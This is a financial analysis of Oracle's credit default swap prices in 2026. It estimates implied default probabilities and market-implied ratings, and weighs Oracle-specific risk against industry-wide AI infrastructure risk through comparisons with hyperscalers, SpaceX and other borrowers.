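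The price of protection on other companies helps a little in estimating Oracle's chance of default. Protection on a BB company cost an estimated 166 bp in July, which implies a 12.9% chance of default. American companies in the BB category have defaulted at a rate of 7.0%, so the implied figure is about 1.8 times too high. Dividing Oracle's implied figures by 1.8 gives roughly 8% on 20 July and 7% to 8% just before the downgrade. This method probably gives the best single estimate, though it relies on a rough price for BB protection. If sellers charged more for Oracle than for other BB companies because an AI slump would hurt so many of their investments at once, the true figure was lower.

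Despite the gap, CDS prices can be better guides to losses than historical averages. *Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* (2020) tested models of losses on a portfolio of loans or bonds, and the models that used default rates from CDS prices appeared to do better than those that used Moody's historical rates. A CDS price can change within hours of news about a borrower, much faster than a historical average does.

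### Market-implied ratings

Another way to avoid the gap is to convert the price into a rating instead of a probability. The provider of a market-implied rating collects CDS prices for many companies, groups them by agency rating and finds the typical price for each grade. It then gives each company the grade whose typical price is closest to that company's price. Because all the prices include a reward for risk, comparing them cancels out most of the distortion.

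Providers generally sell these ratings to subscribers, and none seems to have published one for Oracle in July 2026. The closest published judgment is from January, when CreditSights thought Oracle's bonds traded at BB+, two notches below their BBB rating. In late November, Scott wrote that credit traders were treating Oracle as junk, but by then protection cost far more than in July.

A rough version for July can use the estimate of 166 bp for a BB company and, by scaling the average spread on B bonds in the same way, about 340 bp for a B company. Oracle's estimated price of 165 to 185 bp on 8 July would make it BB. At 203 bp on 20 July, it was about a fifth of the way from BB to B, which is BB or BB-. On this measure, traders put Oracle three notches below S&P's rating just before the downgrade, and two or three below the new rating afterwards.

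Implied ratings move much more often than agency ratings, partly because they follow prices and partly because the grades can be close together. They also reflect influences on the price other than the company's finances. If banks buying Oracle protection as a hedge push its CDS up by 30 bp, the implied rating falls even though Oracle's finances haven't changed.

### When spreads widen without a missed payment in sight

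An investor who plans to hold default protection on Oracle for a year cares more about how the price of that protection changes than about whether Oracle defaults. A BBB- company is much more likely to be downgraded than to default. In an average year, 8.7% of companies that S&P rated BBB- at the start had fallen to junk by the end, while 0.21% had defaulted.

For a fund that insures the debt of a typical BBB- company, most of the expected gain in the first year comes from a possible downgrade to junk. Suppose the fund insures $10 million of debt and a downgrade would raise the CDS price by 100 bp. The fund would gain roughly $400,000 from the downgrade, which has an 8.7% chance of happening, so the expected gain is about $35,000. A default would pay $6 million, but its chance is 0.21%, so the expected gain is less than $13,000.

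The formula can't separate the two causes of the extra 100 bp after a downgrade. Some of the increase would reflect a greater chance of default in later years, which the formula would be right to count. The rest would reflect forced selling, which pushes bond prices down without making the company less able to pay.

Fear of new borrowing also raises the implied chance of default. When the price of protection fell by 17% after Oracle's February funding plan, the formula's five-year chance of default fell from 11.3% to 9.5%. Selling shares made Oracle safer, but part of the fall came from investors no longer expecting so many new bonds.

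The price was rising again within weeks, which Spinel Capital takes as evidence for the opposite view. It argues that the plan settled only where Oracle's next money would come from and left the larger problem, Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, unresolved. This is a fair reason to think some of the later widening reflected default risk, but we can't tell how much from it.

### Reading a headline percentage

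On 20 October 2026, *Credit Default Swaps for Oracle, Broadcom, and Nvidia continue to widen out* (Mark, 2026) put the probability of default at 23% for Oracle, 12% for Broadcom and about 8% for Nvidia. The headline gave no period or recovery rate. The Oracle figure must cover about five years, because a 23% chance of default within one year would imply a CDS price of more than 1,500 bp, four times the record BriefTea reported in December.

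A reader can turn such a percentage back into a price:

CDS spread ≈ −ln(1 − probability) ÷ 5 × (1 − recovery rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a 40% recovery rate, the October figures correspond to about 314 bp for Oracle, 153 bp for Broadcom and 100 bp for Nvidia. Insuring Oracle's debt then cost about three times as much as insuring Nvidia's, and about 55% more than at the July high of 203 bp. These comparisons are valid as long as every figure covers the same period and assumes the same recovery rate.

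The actual chance of default is usually lower than the published one, so the 23% figure doesn't mean that 23 out of 100 companies like Oracle would fail, or that Oracle was close to missing a payment. The actual chance could still be higher than 23%, because sellers of protection can be too confident, and because a recovery rate above 40% would mean a higher implied probability at the same price. The percentage also doesn't show whether buyers were worried about Oracle in particular or about everyone who had borrowed to build data centres.

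## Whether investors were pricing Oracle's risk or that of AI infrastructure

Insurance against an Oracle default was expensive in July 2026. Investors may have doubted Oracle itself, which had more debt for its size and less cash than its rivals. Or they may have doubted that AI data centres would pay off for anyone, and bought insurance on Oracle's debt to act on that doubt. Insurance on other AI borrowers' debt should also have become more expensive if investors doubted the whole industry, but stayed cheap if they doubted only Oracle.

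The evidence up to mid-July suggests, though not overwhelmingly, that investors were mainly pricing Oracle's own risk. A rough calculation attributes more than half of the rise in the price of Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS) to the company itself. The autumn evidence favours AI infrastructure risk as the explanation, because CDS on SpaceX, which had far more cash, became expensive almost as fast as Oracle's.

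### Oracle and its four richer rivals

On 17 July, MUFG compared the cost of five-year default protection on the largest hyperscalers. Judging by the credit rating listed beside each price, protection cost 76 basis points (bp) for Meta, 57 bp each for Alphabet and Amazon, and 48 bp for Microsoft, an average of just under 60 bp. Protection on Oracle cost 189 bp, more than three times that average.

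All five companies were building data centres on a huge scale and would suffer if demand for AI disappointed. But Oracle had leverage of 4.3, against less than 1 at each of the other four, and relied on OpenAI for about half of its contracted revenue. A general fear of AI spending can't by itself explain why lenders wanted three times as much from Oracle.

But the other four cost more to insure than their ratings would suggest. Protection on the index of investment-grade companies cost 51 bp, and MUFG put the average rating in a comparable bond index at A-. S&P rates Meta three notches above A-, yet protection on Meta cost 25 bp more than the index. Alphabet and Amazon are rated four or five notches above A-, and they also cost slightly more than the index. Even Microsoft, which has the top rating of AAA, cost only 3 bp less. Investors were charging all four for something that their ratings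 didn't capture, most likely AI spending.

In June 2025 Oracle already had the lowest credit rating of the five and more than $90 billion of borrowings, but protection against its default cost only 36 bp. The difference a year later was how much it had to spend on data centres, so even the part of the price specific to Oracle was mostly about AI.

### Records at other companies

Oracle's CDS reached 215 bp on 27 July, and CDS prices for Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceX had also recently hit records, according to Sina's *敲响警钟！英伟达、甲骨文、Alphabet等AI巨头CDS均升至纪录高位* (2026). Nvidia's reached about 82 bp and Alphabet's 67 bp.

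These records mean less than Oracle's because a record is much easier to set over eight months than over eighteen years. As Sina points out, CDS on Alphabet began trading in November 2025, and Nvidia's have traded actively only since then. The prices were also still low. If the recovery rate is the usual 40%, 67 bp implies a 5.4% chance that Alphabet would default within five years, and the true chance was probably far smaller. Moody's analysts, quoted by Axios, wrote that month that credit metrics were "still very strong for most of these companies".

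Still, Alphabet's price rose about 18% in ten days, from 57 to 67 bp, while Oracle's rose 14% from MUFG's figure. Investors had a specific reason to reassess Alphabet, which had just reported negative free cash flow, but their concern was AI spending, as it was with Oracle.

Apple, by contrast, had cut its AI investment for three quarters in a row, Financial News reports, and its CDS were the cheapest among the big technology companies. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Apple earns so much cash that its CDS might have been cheap whatever it spent on AI. Still, Apple's low CDS prices make it less likely that investors were simply avoiding technology companies.

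### SpaceX's $25 billion sale

A better comparison for Oracle is SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that also rents out computing power for AI. It sold $25 billion of bonds on 23 June, eleven days after it listed its shares. The bonds then fell quickly in price. The table gives MUFG's figures for the bonds' spreads and SpaceX's CDS.

| SpaceX debt | June 2026 (bp) | 17 July 2026 (bp) | Change (bp) |
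|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year bond | 110 | 142 | +32 |
| 7-year bond | 130 | 170 | +40 |
| 10-year bond | 140 | 192 | +52 |
| 20-year bond | 165 | 234 | +69 |
| 30-year bond | 175 | 238 | +63 |
| 5-year CDS | 110 | 158 | +48 |

By 17 July, investors demanded almost as wide a spread to lend to SpaceX as to Oracle. Oracle's ten-year spread was about 196 bp, 4 bp above SpaceX's, and its thirty-year spread was about 255 bp, 17 bp above SpaceX's.

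SpaceX's balance sheet doesn't explain this. In its first quarter as a public company, it had $93.5 billion of cash, more than its total liabilities of $65.5 billion, according to *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026). Lenders were presumably thinking about how SpaceX would spend the cash. It spent $18.4 billion on buildings and equipment that quarter. At that pace, the cash would last about five quarters if the business brought in no money.

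The similar pricing is therefore good evidence that lenders were worried about heavy AI spending in general, not only about Oracle's existing debts. The evidence is imperfect because SpaceX is paying for rockets and satellites as well as AI, and MUFG lists the difficulty of building all three at once among investors' concerns. But AI provided $7.6 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to Scott.

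SpaceX's longest bonds lost the most, as Oracle's had. When each company sold its bonds, the thirty-year spread was 35 bp above the ten-year spread. By 17 July the gap had widened to about 59 bp for Oracle and 46 bp for SpaceX. Investors in both wanted more compensation for lending into the 2040s and 2050s, when data centre earnings are very hard to predict. The large supply of long bonds probably contributed too, since a spread can widen simply because too few investors want that maturity.

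### Bonds that depend on a single data centre

Developers owe some of the debt behind Oracle's expansion. A developer sets up a company that borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to a tenant, whose rent pays the lenders. The lenders take on the tenant's credit risk, as well as the risk that the building is finished late and the risk that, if the tenant leaves, a new one pays less. They should therefore charge more interest than the tenant's own bondholders do, and the difference roughly measures their doubts about the data centre itself.

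The $14 billion of debt for a site in Michigan is one example tied to Oracle. Ranganathan reports that its terms depend on Oracle's rating, so its pricing does little to separate Oracle's risk from that of AI infrastructure, though its spread widened slightly in April after worries about OpenAI.

Meta is a clearer test because few people doubt that it can pay its rent. Yet the interest rate on $12 billion of borrowing for a Meta data centre in Texas came close to junk levels in July, according to Financial News. Five-year protection against a default by Meta itself cost 76 bp, about a quarter of the cost for the junk index. Lenders to the Texas project may have wanted a higher rate because its debt was harder to sell or ran for longer, or because Meta hadn't guaranteed all of it. In any case, they were charging for project risks unrelated to Oracle.

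### Splitting Oracle's rise in two

A simple way to separate the two explanations is to assume that whatever happened to Oracle's four rivals would have happened to Oracle anyway:

Common part = average rise in the rivals' CDS prices

Oracle's own part = rise in Oracle's CDS price − common part

The price of protection on Oracle's debt rose 153 bp, from 36 bp in June 2025 to 189 bp in MUFG's July chart. Protection on its rivals hardly traded in mid-2025, so their starting prices are hard to establish. But those prices can't have been below zero, so the rise they shared with Oracle can't be more than their July average of 59.5 bp. That is 39% of Oracle's rise, which leaves at least 61% specific to Oracle.

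The rivals didn't start at zero, so the table shows results for three more realistic starting points. It also shows a second version of the method, which assumes a common shock multiplies every company's price by the same factor instead of adding the same number of basis points.

| Assumed average for the rivals in mid-2025 | Oracle's own share, equal rise in bp | Oracle's own share, equal percentage rise |
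|---|---|---|
| 20 bp | 74% | 54% |
| 30 bp | 81% | 77% |
| 40 bp | 87% | 89% |

Assuming the rivals started at 20 bp, for example, their average price tripled. If Oracle's price had also tripled, it would have reached about 107 bp, and the remaining 82 bp would be specific to Oracle. In all the estimates, Oracle-specific factors account for more than half of the rise.

These estimates of Oracle's own share are probably too high, because investors also used Oracle's CDS to hedge against the whole industry. An investor who feared a general AI slump bought protection on Oracle rather than on Microsoft, and the method counts that fear as a problem with Oracle. A comparison with SpaceX suggests how large this effect could be. The two companies' ten-year bonds were 4 bp apart, but protection on Oracle cost 31 bp more. If hedging explains the 27 bp difference between those gaps, and the rivals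 started at 30 bp, Oracle's own share drops from 81% to 63%. Hedging probably explains less than 27 bp, because in S&P Global's spring data Oracle's CDS never cost more than 18 bp above its bonds of the same maturity.

The method can also err in the opposite direction, because Oracle's troubles can raise its rivals' prices. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in the main investment-grade index, and 赵 argues that any change in its credit risk spills over to the rest of the market. As a rough check, Oracle's February funding plan narrowed its own spreads by 30 bp and Meta's by 3 bp, about a tenth as much. If bad news has a proportional effect, a 100 bp rise caused by Oracle's own troubles would add about 10 bp to its rivals' prices, which the method would wrongly count as common risk.

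The same shock can also hurt one company much more than another. Suppose AI turns out to be less profitable than expected and two companies each lose $20 billion of yearly earnings. The first, whose finances are close to Oracle's, has $130 billion of debt and earned $30 billion a year before the shock. Its ratio of debt to earnings rises from 4.3 to 13, and it may not survive. The second has $100 billion of debt and earned $150 billion a year. Its ratio rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, so the risk to its lenders barely changes.

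Both companies face the same news, but the method would attribute nearly all of the first company's wider spread to its own weakness. So the 60% to 80% that looks like Oracle's own risk is better described as Oracle's greater exposure to a risk it shares with others. An investor could believe Oracle was well run and still demand a high yield, because the company had so little capacity to absorb disappointing results from AI.

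### Which AI risks the prices could reflect

The most immediate danger for Oracle is that its data centres open late. It can't bill customers for capacity that doesn't exist yet, but it still owes interest on its bonds. Alex Haissl, a share analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn who recommends selling Oracle, told Ranganathan that investors still assumed the sites would open on time and make the expected profits. Delays also hurt the lenders to each site. Delays matter much less to Alphabet or Amazon, which can cover their bills with income from their other large businesses.

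Doubts about OpenAI also affect SoftBank, one of its main backers, and Nvidia. Nvidia was considering guarantees of up to $250 billion to help finance an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio, according to a Financial Times report cited by Financial News. Investors call this circular financing, because a supplier helps a customer raise the money to buy its products. It keeps construction going, but a failure at OpenAI could then cost Nvidia money as well as sales. Nick Ferres of the Singapore fund manager Vantage Point said credit investors had been pricing in this risk, along with the commitments that cloud companies keep off their balance sheets, 财联社 reports.

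Falling prices for computing would hurt every company that rents it out. S&P Global Ratings assumes that AI revenue growth will speed up from 2028 while spending growth slows, and that free cash flow at the six largest hyperscalers will recover no earlier than 2029. It is watching for overcapacity in the meantime. If too many data centres open at once, or cheap models such as Kimi K3 reduce what customers will pay, the companies with the most debt have the least time to wait for a recovery. Oracle has the added problem that its leases outlast its customers' contracts by ten years or more.

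Finally, investors may have expected the borrowing to continue indefinitely. Companies had raised $489 billion in AI-related bonds and loans in 2026 by late July, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Axios. S&P expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend up to $737 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. At least five of the ten causes MUFG lists for wider technology spreads concern the supply of debt and investors' capacity to buy it.

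Unlike the others, this last risk can widen spreads even if every borrower repays in full. It also fits July's prices best. Spreads widened even for companies that nobody expected to default, and at SpaceX and Oracle they widened most on long bonds, which the hyperscalers were selling in unusual amounts. The risks from OpenAI and late data centres, however, better explain why Oracle paid so much more than Alphabet.

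### The case that lenders worried too much

Oracle's defenders could point to its rapid growth. In the three months to August, revenue rose by 29.6% from a year earlier to $19.35 billion, and cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled, according to Scott. Contracted revenue reached $664 billion, up from $638 billion in May.

Oracle's cash figures were better than many lenders had feared. It spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter, and its free cash flow was −$5.4 billion. This implies that operations generated about $23 billion, compared with $32 billion in all of fiscal 2026. Customers' prepayments probably explain much of the increase. S&P had forecast free cash flow of −$42 billion for the full year, about eight times the first-quarter outflow.

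Oracle had also shown that it would sell shares to protect its investment-grade rating. In February this calmed lenders who had treated its debt like junk for weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026).

Some investors thought Oracle's yields were high enough to compensate for the risks. Robert Cohen of DoubleLine Capital, an American bond manager that had warned of an AI bubble, said in late November that yields already reflected the dangers and that the debt was worth buying. Protection against an Oracle default then cost about 377 bp a year. An investor who assumed a 10% chance of default within five years and a 40% recovery rate would expect to lose about 1.3% a year, while selling protection would have paid almost three times as much.

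Sceptics accept most of these facts but doubt how much they should reassure a lender. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, told Ranganathan that an investment case built on future revenue is tenuous when the customers are risky or burn cash. Such customers may not have the money to pay what their contracts require. Andrew Chang of S&P, who kept Oracle at investment grade, said that AI demand must be at least as strong in several years as it is now for Oracle to meet its lease payments.

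The good quarter also looks weaker when examined closely. A prepayment is cash that Oracle would otherwise have collected later, so it raises cash flow in one year and lowers it in a later one. Spending $28.5 billion every quarter would come to $114 billion a year, well above Oracle's guidance of $90 billion to $95 billion. Either Oracle would have to slow its spending over the rest of the year or the guidance was too low, as it had been in fiscal 2026.

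Lenders were counting on Oracle to sell shares, but the lower the share price, the more shares it must sell to raise the same amount. In November, Oracle sold about 86 million shares at $116 to raise $10 billion. At $100, it would have needed to sell 100 million. Share sales therefore dilute existing shareholders most when the price is low, which is also when lenders most need Oracle to raise equity.

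I think the sceptics give good reasons to believe that Oracle could fail if AI disappointed, but few to believe that failure was more likely than the price of its debt already implied.

### What happened from August to December

If investors were worried only about Oracle, its CDS prices should have risen relative to those of other AI borrowers in the months after the downgrade, whereas fear for the whole industry should have raised all of them together.

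| Date | Oracle five-year CDS (bp) | Other AI borrowers and news |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 215, recent high | Rivals at around 80 bp |
| Late August | about 218 | – |
| 24 September | – | Reports of trouble at Oracle's New Mexico site |
| 14 October | 288 | SoftBank 424 bp, CoreWeave above 1,000 bp |
| 2 November | – | Oracle sells $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes |
| 24 November | 356 | Nvidia about 143 bp |
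| 25 November | 377 | SpaceX 296 bp, CoreWeave 1,314 bp |
| 4 December | 384.87 | OpenAI reported to have missed its revenue target |

The late-August figure comes from Duprey, who reports that Oracle's price rose 73% in the three months to 25 November. Nearly all of the increase therefore came after August.

September's news concerned a single project, a data-centre campus in New Mexico called Project Jupiter. Oracle had sent its developer a "force majeure" notice, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*. Companies use such notices to suspend an obligation when something beyond their control goes wrong. Oracle reportedly wanted to delay its payments if the campus failed to open in 2028 as planned. The project had run into delays with a gas pipeline and legal challenges over its water and air permits. Oracle said the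 project remained on schedule, and the developer's owner, Blue Owl, said the notice didn't change anyone's financial commitments.

*Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* (Duprey, 2026) reports that banks had lent $18 billion to the project and that its debt was already trading below face value. Oracle's force majeure notice created a conflict between the project's lenders and Oracle's own bondholders. If Oracle can postpone rent on an unfinished site, it has more cash for its bondholders, but the project's lenders have to wait. Even so, Oracle's shares fell by about 4% that morning, since a late site also delays revenue from OpenAI.

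October's shock began at CoreWeave, a loss-making company that rents out AI data centres and owes nearly $50 billion. Its shares fell 15% on 14 October, and its bonds due in 2032 dropped to 77 cents on the dollar. Oracle's CDS rose by 26 bp that day and SoftBank's by 24 bp, while CDS on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia all reached new records, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. These simultaneous rises suggest that investors feared for the whole industry. Demand for protection rose even on Apple, although no company whose CDS had jumped had defaulted or signalled that it might, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026).

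By late November, protection on Oracle cost twice as much as in mid-July, and other AI borrowers weren't far behind.

| Company | July (bp) | November (bp) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 189 | 377 | 2.0 |
| SpaceX | 158 | 296 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia | 82 | 145 | 1.8 |

Nvidia's figures are hard to interpret because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned within two weeks in November, and S&P put the company's AA rating under review over the board's handling of it. In October, before this happened, protection on Nvidia had cost only about 100 bp. SpaceX is a better comparison. Protection on its debt rose by 138 bp, against 188 bp for Oracle. If SpaceX's rise measures the common part, that part accounts for almost three-quarters of Oracle's increase. The split between common and Oracle-specific risk was nearly the reverse the year before.

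A general rise in the price of corporate CDS doesn't explain the rise in Oracle's. The main index of investment-grade CDS was at its highest since 31 March, 财联社 reports, so it had only returned to its spring level, while Oracle's CDS price was almost double its March record.

On 4 December the bad news was that OpenAI's revenue had been running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Now Finance's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*. Oracle's contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total revenue. Oracle's CDS rose by 21 bp to a record 384.87 bp, and its shares closed below $100 for the first time since May 2023. Hours earlier Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, had warned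 that Oracle's dependence on OpenAI might prove to be one of the worst decisions any company has made, according to Phillips's *One of the Worst Decisions in Business History* (2026).

BriefTea reports that Oracle's bond yields also rose to records, reaching 8.47% on its 2031 bonds and 8.91% on its 2036 bonds. Subtracting the CDS price from the 2031 yield leaves about 4.6%, a plausible yield for a five-year Treasury after the autumn's rise in interest rates. The bond and CDS markets were therefore pricing Oracle's risk at roughly the same level, so hedging alone is unlikely to have pushed up the CDS price.

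When Oracle sold five-year and ten-year notes in February, the ten-year notes yielded 0.74 percentage points more. By December the gap between the 2031 and 2036 bonds was only 0.44 points. Changes in Treasury yields may explain some of the narrowing, but short-term yields also rise towards long-term ones when lenders start to worry about the next few years. In July, investors had mostly marked down Oracle's longest bonds, whose repayment depends on what data centres earn in the 2040s and beyond. By December they were also demanding high yields to lend until 2031, a period that covers most of OpenAI's contract.
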